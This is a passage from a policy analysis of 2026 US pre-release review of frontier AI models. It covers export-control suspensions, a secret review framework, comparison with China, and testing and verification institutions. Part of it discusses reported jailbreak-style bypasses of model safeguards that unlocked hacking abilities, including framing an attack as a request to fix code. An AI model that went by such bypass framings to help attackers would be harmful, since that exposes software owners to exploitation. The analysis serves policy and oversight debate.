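4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not limit how long they can have it before public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners 13 days, the time OpenAI gave them for GPT-5.6, it would release the model to the public about six weeks after giving it to the government.

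The order describes the framework as voluntary and says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under the order if officials kept a model too long or rejected the partners it proposed.

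Formally, a developer can refuse without penalty. But Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the scheme was never going to stay voluntary. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access, so taking part has commercial value. Reddy also considers that a developer might decline to take part, betting that the government will do nothing, and make the scheme irrelevant. Ten days after the order, the government's treatment of Anthropic made that bet look much riskier.

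### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable.

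At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit that September, alleges that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

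The government's reasons are known mainly from the legal grounds in the letter and from press reports, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises. One ground was an unacceptable risk that the models would be used for military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and reach the models' unrestricted hacking abilities, which included finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. If that was right, a foreign intelligence service could have used a publicly sold product to prepare attacks, and every day of discussion would have given it more time. Mayer Brown, a law firm otherwise sceptical of the letter, accepts that public information about the models' abilities gives the concern a factual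 basis.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if this justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything new.

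The two accounts may well describe the same technique, because an intruder can pose as a programmer who wants a flaw fixed. It matters whether the bypass opened up the full range of hacking abilities or only this task, but outsiders can't tell without the evidence that officials relied on. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the problem minor, but its point about the standard is a good one. By December 2025 AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a rule against any bypass would have kept all of them off the market.

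On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Protect Democracy complains that their names and the criteria for choosing them are still secret. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen security.

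### Export control by private letter

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions because they carry a particular risk. An exporter normally needs a licence when published rules require one for its product, the destination or the buyer, but an is-informed letter takes effect without a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Those letters concerned specific customers, while the one to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

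Mayer Brown raises several legal doubts about using such a letter for access to a model. One is whether the department can control a model at all. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another product, and the letter didn't identify one. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered only the weights.

Using a model over the internet also probably doesn't count as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the weights or the source code. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software of this kind is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department doesn't already have that power.

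Finally, the rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter required a licence for Canadians and Britons too.

The government can answer some of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the letter also cites, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The old opinions dealt with ordinary software, not a service that can write attacks on request. A court might accept that argument for China and Russia, but less readily for the whole world.

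Even if the letter was lawful, export control is a poor tool for deciding whether a model should be released. It restricts who receives a technology, but the worry here was what the model would do for anyone who got past its safeguards. The letter left Americans free to use Fable 5, though an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a Russian spy. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users quickly enough.

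Such a letter is hard to challenge. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn this one, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Export regulations generally allow an internal appeal to an Under Secretary of Commerce, but he works for the Secretary, who signed this letter. A court may also dismiss a case as moot once the government withdraws the order.

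### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

On the day Anthropic received its partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and gave the government their names. It said it did this at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI went ahead with it the next day.

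The request delayed the broad launch by 13 days. The administration published no order and cited no legal authority. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened the company, and it may have wanted a staged release to keep good relations or because it thought one prudent. But everyone involved knew that Anthropic's most advanced models had disappeared from the market two weeks earlier. That context matters under the Supreme Court's test, and a reasonable company would have taken the request seriously.

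A rough calculation shows why. Suppose complying costs a developer 13 days of sales, while refusing carries a probability *p* that the government will suspend the model for *n* days. If every day of sales is worth the same, complying is cheaper when:

*p* × *n* > 13

If the developer expects a suspension to last 18 days, it should comply only if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 72%, but if it fears a 90-day suspension, a 14% chance is enough. On 26 June, Fable 5 was still offline and OpenAI could not have known when it would return. An order with no end date therefore puts more pressure on developers to comply with every later request, even if officials never mention the order. The calculation probably understates this pressure, because customers who lose a model they have built products on may not come back.

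### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework required by the June order had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not publish it.

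People briefed on those meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Open-weight models are reportedly outside the framework, although they can't be recalled once released.

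Protect Democracy requested the text of the US government's pre-release AI review framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides agreed on a narrower request in September, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in early November.

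The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- To show its legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order that included discussion with Justice Department lawyers, and withheld that too.
- The other 28 records are messages telling developers which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

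The messages show that clearance began the day before GPT-5.6's limited preview and continued for weeks after the framework was finished. It was therefore more than an improvised response to two models in June. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, so developers had apparently submitted their own customers for approval.

One ground for withholding the framework is an exemption for properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what an official told Axios in August: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials may have later classified some or all of the text. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

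Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmarks than for the procedure. Publishing the benchmarks would spoil them and could show attackers which abilities officials fear most. Neither reason applies to rules on who decides, how long the decision may take or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Protect Democracy says it is not asking for the classified benchmarks.

### How much choice developers had

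| Case | Refusal without penalty | Known criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, as written | Yes | The procedure is public, but the benchmark is classified | None under the order |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, because defying export controls can be a crime | No, since the letter gave no details of the concern | Possible, but on narrow grounds |
| GPT-5.6 | Doubtful, given what had just happened to Anthropic | None published | None, as there was no order to challenge |
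| August framework | Yes in name, but the consequences of refusing are unknown | Known to companies that have seen the text | Unknown |

The Anthropic case was literally licensing, because the company needed a government licence to serve foreign customers. Since it couldn't serve only Americans, it effectively needed that licence to release the models at all.

The government used a much gentler method with GPT-5.6, a request, but this left OpenAI with less chance of a court hearing. American courts review agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a request has none. OpenAI would have had to refuse and provoke an order before it could take its case to a judge, and its model might have been offline in the meantime.

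The term de facto licensing therefore fits closed models from the leading companies in the summer of 2026. A Mondaq commentary on the order also predicts that taking part will be almost mandatory, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. The term doesn't fit the whole industry. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

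The White House accord of September contains no veto over releases. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a shift from government scrutiny to self-policing. But the accord does not repeal the June order or limit the Commerce Department's powers, so officials could send another letter at any time.

### Favouritism and political conditions

Critics on the left and right worry that officials could use this control for political ends. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing the model of a competitor in which his family had invested. Because the choices are secret, outsiders might not find out.

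Before the order existed, Loesel (2026) made a related argument from a free-market perspective in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. If government approval is the last thing a developer needs before it can earn revenue, officials can extract concessions. At first they may ask for proof that a model won't help to build a cyberweapon. Later they, or a different administration, may ask why its answers conflict with federal policy. A developer with a finished model awaiting release might well give in, and the public would see only a slightly different product.

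Critics have some grounds for suspicion. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Allen (2026) calls the designation retaliation in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, which sets out Protect Democracy's case. When only Anthropic received an export letter in June, some observers suspected that officials were singling it out.

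The evidence for favouritism is still weak. OpenAI also had to wait, even though it had signed a Pentagon contract for classified work. Anthropic did fare worse, losing products already in use while OpenAI negotiated a staged launch. But the difference may only reflect timing, because Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the bypass and GPT-5.6 wasn't. Because the government did not publish its reasons, it is harder for people to check whether it held both companies to the same standard, and harder for honest officials to clear themselves.

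Secret rules can also distort competition without any political motive. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers commented on the draft and know what reviewers expect, while most makers of open-source models had no part in the preview. A startup that has to guess at the rules may prepare the wrong evidence, or learn too late that it should have asked for a review. Customers are also affected, since a security company left off the partner list may not know why it was excluded, or that a competitor already has the model.

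### The case for acting quickly

Supporters of executive control can reply that dangerous capabilities emerge faster than legislatures can pass laws. Fable 5 was already on sale to the public when officials heard of the bypass, and waiting for a statute, or even a court hearing, could have let attackers use the model for weeks. Just Security criticizes the letter but concedes that, without broader safety rules, the department may have had no other tool. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

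A short delay can also help if trusted partners use it to repair software flaws. In July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of such flaws and ranks them for repair, so the time had a practical use. A delay of two to six weeks does the public little harm, and open-weight models probably wouldn't catch up in that time because they lag much further behind at hacking.

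This is a good argument for letting officials act first, but it doesn't justify withholding the reasons afterwards. American courts already make this distinction. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the letter's known terms didn't require the government to justify them to anyone independent. Officials could have suspended the model that evening, shown Anthropic their evidence the next day and still kept the technical details from the public.

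The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Both accept the emergency power but object to how the administration used it. The bills before Congress offer several ways to limit it.

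Loesel prefers to rely on voluntary testing at CAISSI. Developers would share models with significant new capabilities a few weeks before release, as Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had proposed, and the government could use the time to prepare. This needs no new law but gives officials much less leverage. If a developer refused to fix what the testers found, officials would again have to look for an old statute that might let them stop a release, as they did on 12 June.

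### China's registration system

Loesel presents China as a warning because registration there turned into approval. The rules were light at first. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days after launching the service.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, extended this filing duty to chatbots and similar products and added a security assessment. Article 17 applies both requirements to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. The measures don't cover research, internal use or services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China.

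In practice, companies wait for approval because regulators withhold registration until they are satisfied, although Article 17 does not explicitly require companies to wait. A company tests its model and submits the results to the provincial office, which reviews them and passes the case to the national regulator. An approved service must display its registration number. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and gave some users access, but it opened the service to everyone only on 31 August, after receiving approval.

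Officials use the tests to control political content as well as to limit harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. A technical standard issued in 2024 requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining state power, so a model that fails to censor political questions can fail its safety assessment.

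Calling the procedure a filing may have had a legal advantage. China's Administrative Licensing Law generally bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are ministry rules. Filing gave the regulators much the same control without being called a licence. The White House framework is somewhat similar, since it is voluntary but ends with officials clearing a list of customers.

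A Chinese company that launches a public chatbot without registering it risks an order to take it offline. Chinese companies know more about the formal criteria than American companies outside the White House meetings, because the measures and the technical standard are public, but officials have wide discretion over what counts as politically harmful. Chinese law lets companies challenge administrative decisions in court, but a company whose application goes unanswered has no clear decision to challenge, and the courts are under Communist Party leadership.

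The system is also far broader than anything in the United States. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services, most of them far from the frontier. So many approvals suggest that the system mainly shapes models' outputs and blocks relatively few models from release.

American developers also have protections that Chinese ones lack. Anthropic publicly disputed the government's evidence within hours, Altman told the public who had asked for the delay, and a customer sued the Commerce Department. A developer that declines to share its next model under the framework can still lawfully release it unless officials find another legal power to stop it. In China, a public chatbot can't lawfully operate unless the regulator has registered it, so the regulator needs no other power to stop a release.

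## Who tests the models and who decides

Any system for holding back dangerous models involves four jobs: setting the standard, testing the model against it, deciding what to do about the result, and hearing the developer's appeal. One body can do all four, which is quick and cheap, but then nobody else is well placed to notice its mistakes.

A body that both sets the standard and runs the tests can keep using a test that measures the wrong thing. If it also makes the decision, it may skew the results towards the outcome it wants. If the official who blocked a model also hears the appeal, the developer has to persuade that official to admit a mistake.

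In the White House's voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold of hacking ability and determines which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility because no outside expert can catch an error. The NSA may also want some of these models for its own hacking, which is another reason to get a second opinion.

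The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work for a government agency under long-term agreements but aren't part of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, 12 federal agencies sponsor 42 of them. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

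The proposal would make the assessors independent of the developers, but less clearly independent of the NSA, which is itself part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors one of the proposed assessors, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that works mainly for another department, such as Energy, would be a better check on the NSA's judgement. The proposal also does not address appeals.

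### Four kinds of tester

A research centre of this kind is close to a state institute. A government could instead rely on private verifiers it licenses, on evaluators who work inside the developer's offices, or on the developer's own tests.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Security clearance | Who pays | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State institute | What the developer agrees to, unless a law requires more | Strong but small teams, with salaries below the industry's | Easiest to arrange | Taxpayers | Independent of the developer, but exposed to political pressure |
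| Licensed private verifier | What the law or the contract provides | Can pay more, but the profession is new | Possible, but slower | Usually the developer | Depends on who chooses the verifier and who can dismiss it |
| Embedded evaluator | Can be the best of any outsider, including training and internal use | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer | Developer or government | At risk from daily contact with the people under review |
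| Developer | Complete | Usually the best knowledge of its own model | Some staff | Developer | None |

### CAISSI's resources and its line to the White House

Developers have promised the American state institute, CAISSI, good access to their models, but the agreements are voluntary. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it models with few or no safeguards before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The Commerce Department removed its description of the three new agreements from its website that month, without explanation. CAISSI also leads a group of testers from several agencies, including the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, so it can draw on secret information about weapons that a private company would struggle to get.

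Some sources put CAISI's budget at $10 million and others at $15 million. Both figures are right for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, but only the larger one includes a loan. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) records that Congress gave CAISI $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. The think tank IFP explains that CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Half of the loan brings the year's total to about $15 million. The loan covered only those two years, so unless officials have replaced it, $10 million is now the better figure.

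IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and leaves nothing for computing. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, but officials prepared it before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

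Money is also the main obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants them to serve for limited periods. They would bring current knowledge, but someone who expects to return to OpenAI or Anthropic in two years may hesitate to offend either company. A bill by Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

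CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since August.

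In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of particular models. CAISSI has since helped Scale AI introduce the DualChem chemistry test, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI's research was still not being published.

It is also unclear who directs CAISSI's work. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The report, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, cites a White House official who blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had recently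 asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, so the only accounts of the arrangement are anonymous.

Being closer to the White House could make CAISSI more useful, because its results might have more influence on the people who decide and perhaps attract more money. CAISSI apparently tested one of Anthropic's suspended models days before the government took them offline in June, but Transformer found that its work had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders.

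Secrecy makes this arrangement worrying, though. If political staff can ask CAISSI to soften a finding, and CAISSI doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell if anything changed. The White House could still get quick advice if CAISSI published a summary of each assessment, with the dangerous details removed, on a date that no political appointee can change.

### AISI's access depends on Washington

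Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press reports that it has eight times the funding. The ratios differ because only Transformer counted the loan. Both imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

AISI's work has also produced more public results than CAISSI's. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their safety documents listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISSI. This is only weak evidence about the quality of the two teams, because CAISSI may have found flaws that it or the developers kept secret. AISI can't block a release either, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister.

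AISI's weakness is that the companies whose models it most needs to test are American. In September 2026 news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. AISI confirmed in a letter that month that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express reports that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

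Asked about the dispute, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so any interruption to its work with OpenAI was short. But British law gives the institute no right to demand a model, and a developer that wants to stay on good terms with Washington may well comply with a White House request.

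This matters to Americans too, because AISI's published results are currently one of the few outside checks on what CAISSI and the NSA conclude in private, and the reports suggest that the White House can delay that check. Britain could require access as a condition of selling a model to British customers. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access for an evaluation. A developer could respond by keeping its newest model off the British market, as Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 off every market outside the United States. Such a law would therefore work best if several large markets adopted it together.

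### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The bill that Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July would give most of the testing to private companies. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's conduct are good enough. The verifier would review internal use of models as well as their release.

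To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and how it will keep them up to date. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve the plan and could revoke the licence if the verifier departed from it or its methods became obsolete. Verifiers would therefore write much of the detailed standard themselves. The bill's general standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a particular model meets it.

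Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this approach, thinks competition will produce better tests than a method fixed by law. That is plausible if verifiers compete on quality. But developers choose and pay their verifiers, and a developer in a hurry may prefer a less demanding one.

The bill forbids developers from tying the annual auditor's pay to the audit's results. It does not explicitly ban this for licensed verifiers, and it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also does not restrict a developer's right to replace its licensed verifier with another. Only a few companies are big enough to need a verifier, so a verifier with two clients could lose half its income by displeasing one of them.

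An experiment published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan shows how inaccurate audits can be when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories they inspected reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

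Testing a frontier model is far harder than measuring smoke, so an AI verifier has even more room to give its client the benefit of the doubt. Congress could adopt the Gujarat arrangement fairly easily because the FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to pay for a register. A larger fee could also pay the verifiers, and the Under Secretary could assign one to each developer for a fixed term.

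### What a verifier may tell the government

The bill is stronger on reporting. A verifier doesn't need the developer's consent to tell the government what it found:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier then has 7 days to give an opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
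4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report that within seven days of reaching its conclusion. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A developer can argue with its verifier while the verifier is writing the report, but it can't withhold the finished report.

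The Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the verifier finds a serious weakness that falls short of this, the developer must explain what it plans to do, but the bill does not generally require it to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such weaknesses earlier. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, that the bill would not require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

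Suppose a verifier reports in March that a developer's filters against biological misuse are weak. The developer says it will improve them by autumn, the verifier says this is too slow, and the developer releases a more capable model in May anyway. Unless the release breaks the developer's own framework or some other duty, the Secretary can act only by finding that a catastrophe is imminent, which will be difficult before anyone has misused the model.

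A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This encourages it to report every weakness it can think of, while the wish to keep its client encourages it to report fewer. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few companies would take on work in which one mistake could cost billions. But this immunity means that Fathom's promise of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" depends almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

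The new system would also take time to build. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if Commerce issued that licence on the 180th day, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Who decides, and who hears the appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides alone. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and has to consult them, but can overrule them. A provisional order can take effect before the Secretary has made a full finding. It lasts for up to 45 days, and during that time courts can review it only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

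The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the suspension order and show that the evidence supports it. The Secretary, who issued the order, also decides whether it was right, and either presides over the hearing or picks an officer to do so.

After that, the Secretary can issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it with a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which has to hear the case quickly. A model could be off the market for about six weeks before a judge examined the reasons, and for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. Using a hearing officer from outside the Commerce Department would be a simple improvement and need not slow an emergency order.

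Even so, this is much better than the private letter Anthropic got in June 2026. The Secretary would have to put the basis for a final order in writing, publish it with redactions, and state what the developer must do to have the order lifted. The bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still try to get around this limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

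By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite a report by Politico, the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI does most of the work of developing its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An auditor would need to watch a company's research to check how much of the work people did, since no test of a finished model shows this. The reported changes don't include a new way of choosing or paying verifiers.

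### State laws on auditors

The rewrite matters for state laws because Illinois and California have also turned to outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 uses them to check the largest developers. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, provides for a public registry of AI auditors. Auditors enrol with a state agency, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct.

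A registry is much weaker than the licence in the FRONTIER Act. A developer's customers can use it to look up who the auditor is and whether others have complained, but it doesn't certify that the auditor knows how to test a model. A registry would still help if the state removed auditors who had repeatedly missed serious faults, and the state could set one up well before anyone agreed on what a competent AI auditor has to know.

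The July text would have treated the two states differently. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the text to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's registry might have survived, because it puts duties on auditors and the bill bars only new state duties on developers. Under Trahan's rewrite, a state could keep any law stricter than the federal one. Courts would have to decide what "stricter" means when, for example, a state requires more frequent audits but lets developers choose a less independent auditor.

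### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by sending in government evaluators.

Embedded evaluators can see things that testers with only the finished model can't, such as a training run going wrong or staff starting to use a new model for their own work. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's security records could have learned of the breach of the Australian Medicare portal weeks before the company told the agency that ran the portal. But if the evaluator's contract required OpenAI's permission to speak to outsiders, the evaluator could only have urged the company to tell the agency sooner.

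For now, the companies set the terms of evaluation. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. A law could prevent a developer from removing an evaluator without the regulator's approval and let the evaluator report directly to the government. The evaluators' employer should also rotate them regularly, because people who share an office with a team for years tend to adopt its view of which risks are normal. The American nuclear regulator generally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant for this reason.

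### What Boeing's self-certification shows

A regulator can save money by letting the company's own engineers do much of the checking. American aviation regulators had done this for decades, with a very good safety record, before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA lets manufacturers choose and pay the employees who check designs on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

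In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but information about it reached the FAA in fragments that went to different groups. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

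The House transportation committee went further in September 2020, blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It documented several cases in which Boeing employees with FAA authority had failed to pass on important safety information. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, so government testers would not have fully solved the problem.

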